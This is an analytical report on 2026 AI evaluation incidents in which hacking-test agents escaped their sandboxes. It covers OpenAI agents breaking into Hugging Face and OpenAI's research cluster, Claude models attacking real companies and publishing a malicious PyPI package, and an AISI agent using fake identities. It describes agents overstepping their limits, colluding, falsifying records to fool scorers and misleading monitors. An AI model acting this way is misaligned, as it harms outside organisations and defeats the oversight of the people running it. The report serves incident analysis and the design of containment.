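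Meanwhile, OpenAI began training another experimental model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI described this model as highly persistent. It had access to the store, including whatever earlier models had left there. OpenAI never meant to release the model, which later did most of the hacking.

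When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to this model, it found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more often as training progressed, and that some had earned rewards by doing so. Weak isolation is therefore worse in one respect during training than during testing, because a model in training may learn to look for gaps.

### The alert of 27 June

ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. On 26 June, agents taking this test found a flaw in how the package store renewed old tokens and used it to turn the shared login into administrator access. They created two administrator accounts that evening, and by 29 June they were running their own commands on the store.

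On Saturday 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something in the research environment was scanning the network for open ports. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI does not explain this advice, but it may have seemed reasonable at the time. Agents told to hack will set off hacking alarms, and a responder could take those alarms as a sign that the test is working. The target was a clue that something was wrong, because the store belonged to OpenAI's own infrastructure and was not one of the programs the agents were supposed to attack.

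The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic made the store unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and signs that agents had been running commands. The responders took the store offline. On 5 and 6 July they removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flawed function and limited the kinds of request agents could make. A rebuilt store without the old messages went into service early on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

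The repair came only after an outage, and it addressed the flaw more than the agents' behaviour. By then, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen agents passing messages through the store, one in late May and one on 27 June. The company nevertheless restarted the test with a store that still had an internet connection and let agents leave things for one another. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

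### From the restart to Hugging Face

The new ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents, according to METR, and many ran for several days. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), about three hours after the earliest run in the investigators' data began, an agent used the store to open a public bug tracker.

That afternoon, an agent found that it could still create folders in the store without logging in. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it asked for help in a folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 broadly similar notes. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with its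 hacking filters turned off.

The agents began dividing the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own scores but might help the group.

On 9 July, an agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using to run CyberGym, a related hacking test. The application required no login, and the agents did not breach Modal's own platform. The takeover gave them a machine outside OpenAI from which they could use the internet much more freely than through the store. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they granted write access, and posted them on the board. In all, OpenAI counted four accounts on four other services that its agents used during the incident.

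The agents broke into Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July, another Saturday. These servers process the datasets that users upload, so they routinely open files from strangers. At 04:38, an agent used a file-disclosure flaw in this process to obtain secrets from one of the servers. At 16:07, agents used a code-injection flaw to run a command on a production server for the first time. They then ran code on 41 of these servers, took full control of at least one of the machines they ran on, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they got from one server to administrator or machine-level access in several clusters.

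Hugging Face's second account, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the daily total rose from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July. These counts include only the actions Hugging Face could recover. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym.

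At least one permission check at Hugging Face worked as intended. A GPT-5.6 agent that had obtained a worker's temporary identity could read details of that worker and its machine, but the cluster denied it access to stored secrets. Agents with other identities did obtain such secrets.

The attack was already slowing when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large group of agents had stopped running at once, including the eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. If so, the attack slowed partly by luck, and it could have been considerably worse for Hugging Face.

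Hugging Face had spotted the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort through security data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. Staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

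### A score the agents could already have had

METR, which had access to the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected the scorer to check whether they had found the flag through the intended flaw. OpenAI had first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal ExploitGym's solutions, and Hugging Face had inferred the same from the commands it recovered.

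OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI now agrees that most of the agents already had the correct flag, so stealing answers is a poor explanation for most of what they did.

Agents seem to have started looking for shortcuts because some tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task as one that some model had solved. ExploitGym's developers estimate that a larger share, 30 to 40 per cent, cannot be solved through the intended flaw. Both figures could be right, because a scorer that checks only the flag will count a task as solved even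 if the agent obtained the flag in some other way.

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One described the attack in its reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope" and added that it was arguably unauthorised. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" and gave it six minutes.

The wording of the task may have contributed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt. According to METR, it told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The instruction was sensible, but it also gave an agent with an impossible task and a forbidden answer a reason to disguise where the answer came from.

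Some agents tried to disguise what they had done by tampering with their records. METR found falsified command results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined. All of the falsifications looked like small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the falsified results. Perhaps the monitors rely on a different record, but OpenAI does not say so.

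### What METR was allowed to examine

Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts and used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which the company provided free. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report marks every removal that was important to the conclusions.

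These terms drew criticism. Some readers asked why an inquiry into escaped agents left out the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster and the question of how training had produced the behaviour. Others objected to the word "independent", because OpenAI could redact the text and decline to invite the same people next time. METR partly concedes this second objection. Its staff knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this influenced their judgement in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

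The inquiry also fell short of METR's own standard. The Decoder reports that the group thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The investigators in this inquiry spoke to nine researchers in some depth. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, but it never gave them access to the main model.

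Most transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that a change an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code was malicious.

The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because the investigators traced samples of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain, although OpenAI's findings support its main point. Their investigation provides almost no check on the security of OpenAI's own systems, because it did not cover how far the compromise extended or how well the safeguards worked.

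### The takeover of OpenAI's research cluster

Nearly all the evidence for what happened next comes from OpenAI. On 13 July, agents exploited another previously unknown flaw to run code on the package store, and stole the key that the store used to sign login tokens. This let them forge administrator logins whenever they liked.

Six days later, on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model in a separate test run found the stolen key material and code for forging logins in a part of the store that anyone could read. They did not have to repeat the theft because earlier agents had left everything they needed.

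| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual identity requests connected with the package store |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen tokens to read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores them |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine beneath the store |
| 16:35 | Agents start a privileged pod in the cluster; soon afterwards, a second pod gains access to a copy of a machine's disk |
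| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account on the store |
| 17:34 | An agent solves a hacking task that the test had actually set |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

Most of the damage in the table came after the alert, in the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the tests. The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials to hide, but they might have done so with another day.

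The agents gained administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's research sandboxes. They escaped the store's container through a kernel flaw that was already public, and in the conference talk that Willison quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that some service accounts in the cluster had more permissions than they should have had. OpenAI describes the agents' exploits as creative, and some were, but a patched kernel and narrower permissions would have made the takeover considerably harder.

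### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected.

The connection between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package store. Early that day, OpenAI's responders had also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, ten days after the first secrets leaked from Hugging Face.

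In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar blames basic lapses in monitoring and systems engineering more than the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). OpenAI puts more weight on the models' habits, such as cheating for reward, refusing to give up and adopting goals from other agents. Those habits help explain why the agents tried to get out, but the lapses Haldar describes better explain how long they stayed out.

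OpenAI reports no alert from 9 July, when its network controls blocked a direct connection from a machine that an agent had taken over. Such a block is a fairly clear warning and is easy to monitor. Similar firewall violations had exposed Alibaba's ROME agent. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, but the warnings in May and June had already reached staff, and more alerts would not have helped if OpenAI had responded by letting the test continue.

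### Three boundaries that failed

The boundary between sandbox and host failed on 9 July, when two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines beneath their containers, and again on 19 July, when agents left the store's container through the public kernel flaw. OpenAI describes no escape from a virtual machine to the physical computer. That fits the usual view that virtual machines isolate code better than containers, but it is weak evidence for it, because agents that could already reach the internet and one another had little to gain from the physical computer.

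The boundary between the research network and the internet blocked the one direct attempt that OpenAI describes, but agents got around it through the store and the web cache in May and through the store again in July. The rebuilt store blocked three attempts on 6 July and let one through less than two days after it went into service. Agents found at least four kinds of flaw in the store between May and July, so fixing them one at a time was unlikely to work while the store kept its own internet connection.

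The separation between workloads was the weakest, and its failure was the main reason an attack by a few clever agents became a large one. In May, agents could exchange notes without breaking anything. In July, they no longer had the old shared login, but they could still create folders that other agents could read. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that were attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent after one of them confirmed that it could read files there. If the runs had been properly separated, hundreds of agents would each have had to discover this on their own.

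Agents could also interfere with each other's software. In an attack that began on 9 July, one run replaced a trusted test image in the store's cache with its own. Any later run that requested the trusted image might have received and executed the replacement, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

### Did the agents attack OpenAI's production systems?

OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or the functioning or availability of its products. If so, the boundary between research and production was the only one of the four that did not fail. This does not prove that the boundary was strong, because the agents may not have attacked it.

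The agents had little reason to attack the production systems that held customers' conversations. They were looking for the scorer, records of other test runs and a way to swap the programs they had to hack, and the conversations would have helped with none of these. OpenAI does not describe any control blocking an attempt to enter a production system. The closest thing to a test of that separation was on 19 July, when agents tried stolen credentials on several of OpenAI's cloud management services and created load balancers there. OpenAI has not said whether any of the 956 secrets would have worked on a production system. The agents had less than three hours to try them on one before responders began stopping the tests.

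The absence of harm to customers is weak evidence that the boundary is strong. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 5 per cent chance that the agents would try to enter production, and that a weak boundary would have let them in half the time and a strong one only once in 100 times. The chance of no harm would then be 97.5 per cent with the weak boundary and 99.95 per cent with the strong one, so the good result was almost certain either way. Even if the agents were certain to try, that result would be only about twice as likely with the strong boundary.

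The agents got into another company's production system when they thought it held something useful, and that company's security staff were good enough to catch them. The agents probably never seriously tried to get into OpenAI's production systems. An outside investigator could learn a lot about the boundary between those systems and the test environment by checking what each of the 956 secrets opened, but nobody outside OpenAI has reported doing so.

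## What happened when test environments were connected to the internet by mistake or by choice?

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package store to get online. In several other hacking tests in 2026, agents could connect without an exploit because somebody had left a route open or provided one on purpose.

Most of the accidental cases came from Irregular, a security-testing contractor in Tel Aviv. It builds simulated company networks and measures how well AI models can break into them. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. In a typical capture-the-flag exercise, the agent gets a fictional scenario and, as in ExploitGym, must retrieve a flag from a target machine. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that assessing a model takes at least thousands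 of these runs, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day they had found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

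In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found more runs with internet access, including one from January that contained a fourth break-in, which the July search had missed. In a later assessment, updated on 10 September, Anthropic (2026) attributes the miss to its use of an AI agent for the search, which it chose partly for speed.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 per cent) for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small sample for checking how well the search works. A search that missed 30 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴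 ≈ 0.24).

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Route to the internet | What the model did outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It gave another machine's network address to its target and lost contact | Through machines in the exercise | Found a password on an outsider's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's details |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag on the intended target | A direct connection from its container | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account |
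| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Through machines it was supposed to attack | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing obvious; it followed a clue | Credentials it found during the exercise | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed |

The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions. Claude found a document telling the fictional company's developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for the target to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for the email signup. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

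PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials while running the package, and Claude used them to enter the vendor's live database. The vendor had run untrusted code in a sandbox that contained useful credentials, a mistake that a lab can also make.

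The table shows at least three routes to the internet, although Anthropic describes them all as a misconfiguration. Trying to open a website from the agent's own container before the run would have exposed the route Opus 4.7 used, but probably not the others. To find those, a tester would have had to try every machine and credential in the exercise. As with OpenAI's package store, testers needed to check more than the agent's own connections.

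In three of the four incidents, the model looked beyond the exercise after failing to reach or crack its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's own test software kept the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and offered it a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always took the offer within four turns of losing its target. A working exit does not replace a sealed network, but it takes little effort to provide and would probably have prevented at least one of these break-ins.

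### What the models believed

Anthropic told the model in every prompt that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. In July the company described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It argued that a model told it was offline could reasonably mistake real websites for part of the simulation. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the most recent of the three in that first report, stopped after recognising a real company.

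By September Anthropic had changed its mind and conceded that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. It abandoned the original upload route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

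Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had agreed to take part. Evidence that the business had existed for years made almost no difference in replays. A banner forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model kept interacting with the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less encouraging, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

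These experiments are good evidence about what changes a model's behaviour, because the researchers altered one thing at a time. They are much weaker evidence about what Mythos 5 believed, because Anthropic's attempts to read beliefs from the model's internal activity were inconclusive and other models did much of the grading. But the main result does not depend on knowing what Mythos 5 believed. If it often carried on after acknowledging that the target might be real, the false statement in the prompt cannot fully explain its behaviour.

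A correct prompt might not have been enough either. In replays, Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. The real runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the model would have read an instruction in the opening prompt hundreds of turns before it mattered.

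### One fictional company, three labs

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. OpenAI's models had also been wrongly told that they were offline, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for the site.

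Meta's case followed the next day. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questions the company's containment and monitoring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta's model, too, had mistaken a real company for a fictional one with the same name. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed this.

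According to Irregular, the company had written an exercise in which the model helps a malicious employee steal data from a production database. It gave the model the fictional employer's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Irregular says it normally checks that an invented name does not belong to an existing company or website, but it missed a little-known domain. It then ran the exercise for several customers, and different models attacked that same domain. Opus 4.7 found accounts there with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

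The matching name would have been harmless on a sealed network. Each lab could have discovered that the network was open by testing it beforehand or by examining the traffic from its own model's runs. But Anthropic admits in its August account of its security work that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Because the labs used the same contractor, the same fault could make all their tests fail together.

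Irregular describes the public disclosures as "the same underlying issue" and says they are not materially separate incidents. That description fits the matching name, which affected all three labs, but it is misleading about Anthropic's other cases. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one.

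Woodward also notes that Irregular offers three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, an obscure domain, or someone registering a name after the exercise is written. Irregular's proposal to keep rechecking names directly addresses only the third. Irregular has not published a total number of incidents. It also would not say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

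None of this put the labs' own production systems at obvious risk. Anthropic says the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, and Irregular says it has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached. Moving hacking tests to a contractor separates them from production quite strongly, but it protects only the lab, and the victims here were strangers whose systems happened to be reachable.

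### An approved site with the answers on it

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gained unexpected access through a rule that worked as written. Frontier Security, a US testing company, gave it a benchmark based on AISI's software. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* describes how the model probed its test environment, found that it could reach GitHub, copied the benchmark's public repository and searched the files for solutions.

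Early coverage, including The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, called the incident an escape. On 8 August, Frontier Security clarified that the sandbox had blocked most of the web. The sandbox's list of approved sites included GitHub for package maintenance, according to ComplexDiscovery.

GitHub holds almost everything that programmers publish, including software packages and, in this case, the answer key. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the model lacked guardrails that would have prevented the behaviour. That may be true, but testers cannot rely on a model to behave well when they don't yet know how it behaves. Copying the repository harmed nobody outside the test, but it spoiled the measurement, because a score obtained by looking up the answers does not measure whether the model can do the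 task.

### Open access at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI had left internet access open in its July test partly because real attackers use the internet, and it wanted to see what models could do under similar conditions. The 122 runs covered seven models on two simulated networks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages designed to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that harm was sometimes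 only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment.

No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems, but agents with open internet access had little reason to. But the virtual machines did not isolate the runs from each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to use accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left exposed. GitHub served the same purpose as the package store had at OpenAI, although it belonged to a third party.

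The prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain what agents could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other tests.

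### Why the rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. These rates cannot be meaningfully compared, mainly because the two totals count different things.

All 122 of AISI's runs had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained it, and the company has not said how many had an open connection. If 1,410 did, 6 break-ins would be a rate of about 0.4 per cent. If only 100 did, the rate would be 6 per cent, close to AISI's. The choice of total also affects the rate from the wider search. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but the rate is that low only because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

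The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained access to someone's systems. AISI counted any action that broke the rules, including failed attempts and, in GPT-5.6 Sol's case, registering accounts with outside services. AISI's count might have been close to zero under Anthropic's definition.

The results also depend on the mix of models. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of AISI's runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's counted actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with counted actions must have been Mythos 5's. That gives rates of about 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models took no actions that AISI counted. Even these rates are uncertain, because agents that reused an earlier agent's accounts were not acting independently.

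Anthropic's later simulations suggest that the low rate in its first search was due more to the models' lack of opportunity than to their restraint. Anthropic gave models a simulated internet and a hacking task with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests. Even so, "1 in 23,500" could be a badly wrong estimate of the chance that a lab's model will misbehave once it gets online.

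### Four causes

| Case | Wrong configuration | Wrong statement in the prompt | Access too broad | Nobody watching live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at Irregular | Internet left open by several routes | "No internet access" | None intended | Yes |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Internet left open | "No internet access" | None intended | Not disclosed |
| Meta at Irregular | Internet left open | Not disclosed | None intended | Not disclosed |
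| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | No, the list worked as written | Not disclosed | All of GitHub, when the test needed packages | Not disclosed |
| AISI | No, the access was deliberate | In some runs, the task seemed impossible within the rules | The open internet, when the test needed tools | Only general security monitoring |

The causes need different remedies. A tester can find a wrong configuration by trying every route before a run, but AISI would have learned from that test only that its internet access was working. AISI needed to decide which sites its agents required, and Frontier Security needed to check what else was on a site it had approved. Correcting a false prompt removes one reason for a model to ignore the evidence, though Mythos 5 often continued even without that reason.

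Live monitoring could have limited the damage in several of these cases, but Irregular argues that it is difficult. It says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

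Irregular is right that spot checks would rarely work. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests, and a random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 7 per cent chance of including any of the seven runs. But a simple rule at the network's edge could have raised an alarm the first time the supposedly sealed network sent traffic to a public address, without anyone having to judge whether an attack looked legitimate. Mythos 5 made its first such connection around its thirtieth action, more than 1,300 actions before it published the package.

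AISI could not use that rule because its agents were allowed online. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July after detecting data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun three days earlier, and it might have gone unnoticed for longer if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

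A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it treated the model's claims that everything was simulated as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

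## How often does isolation between tenants fail?

The 2026 incidents involved too few organisations to estimate a general failure rate. Cloud companies have a longer record, because they have run unrelated customers' programs side by side for about twenty years. They call each customer a tenant, and tenant isolation means keeping tenants that share hardware or a service from reaching one another. AI labs rent computers from these companies and use much of the same software to keep their own workloads apart.

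### What anyone can count

No cloud provider appears to publish the number of isolation failures per customer per year, which would be the most useful figure. The closest thing to a public dataset is the Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database, a community-run list started in 2022. It records flaws in cloud services but not how many customers used each service while it was vulnerable, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

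Flaws that researchers publish are the easiest to count, but the total depends heavily on how many people are looking, and where. A provider that pays outsiders to test its services may look worse than one that discourages them, even if its services are safer. Researchers also tend to stop once they have shown they could read another customer's data, so they partly infer how far a flaw reached.

Known attacks are much rarer, and any count of them is a minimum because a provider can find only the misuse that its logs recorded, and it usually searches those logs itself. Storm-0558's use of a stolen Microsoft key is still the clearest case of hackers crossing between a cloud provider's customers, and Microsoft learned of it from a customer.

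Tests in which people or models try to escape give a rate, because the testers know how many attempts there were. But testers often plant a weakness, run the test without defenders, and tell the model to escape. The chance of escape under those conditions may be far from the chance in normal operation.

Even a record with no failures could be misleading. Suppose a provider serves a million customers for five years without a failure. A standard rule of thumb for zero failures divides three by the amount of observation, here five million customer-years, which puts the yearly failure rate per customer very probably below one in 1.6 million. But the rule assumes that customers fail independently. If the danger is a flaw in one service that all of them share, the provider has only five years of observation of a single service. The upper limit from the same rule is then 0.6 failures a year, each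 of which could affect every customer.

### Flaws that crossed between customers

The table lists flaws that could have let one customer reach another, by the date on which they became public.

| Flaw | Cause | Reach | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB, Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB, August 2021 | A notebook feature gave access to other customers' notebooks | Full access to several thousand customers' databases | Microsoft found none |
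| Hugging Face, April 2024 | Uploaded models ran on machines whose cloud identity had too many permissions | Other customers' private models | None reported |
| Replicate, May 2024 | Uploaded models could reach a shared job queue | Other customers' prompts and results | None reported |
| SAP AI Core, July 2024 | Weak network rules and internal services without logins | Customers' cloud credentials and private AI files | None reported |
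| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, September 2024 and July 2025 (CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266) | Flaws in software that gives containers the use of a GPU | The host machine and everything on it | None reported |
| Microsoft Entra, September 2025 (CVE-2025-55241) | An old interface did not check which tenant a token came from | Administrator access to almost any tenant | Microsoft found none |
| VMScape, September 2025 | The processor did not fully separate a virtual machine's activity from its host's | Secrets in the memory of the virtual machine monitor | None reported |
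| LeakyLooker, Google Looker Studio, March 2026 | Nine flaws in a reporting tool | Reading, adding and deleting data in other customers' databases | None reported |
| Dify, June 2026 | Three flaws in a platform for building AI applications | Data of other tenants in Dify's cloud service | None reported |
| CosmosEscape, Azure Cosmos DB, July 2026 | A sandbox escape exposed a key for the whole platform | Every database in the service | Microsoft found none |
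| Google Vertex AI Workbench, 2026 | A notebook held a real user's credentials | That user's whole cloud account | None reported |
| Azure Data Explorer, 2026 | A shared dashboard could carry an attacker's query | The victim's private data | None reported |
| Google Cloud Monitoring, 2026 | A shared dashboard ran queries with the viewer's permissions | The viewer's private data | None reported |

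Cosmos DB, one of Microsoft's main database services, appears twice, and the security company Wiz found both flaws. In 2021, Wiz's researchers could get the primary keys of other customers' databases through a notebook feature, which Security Magazine reported Microsoft had turned on automatically for every new database since that February. Wiz's technology chief called the key "a long-lasting secret", according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine'*. Security Affairs quotes Wiz as saying that it obtained 25 secrets, used only six and believed it had nearly been able to take over the entire service.

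Four years later, Wiz got into the same service by a different route and found another long-lived secret. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes a key that could retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account. The researchers reached this key by escaping a sandbox on a gateway that handled many customers' queries, according to InfoQ (2026). Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked that route two days later, which it could do quickly because little depended on it. Replacing the key in every region took until July 2026 because the whole platform depended on it.

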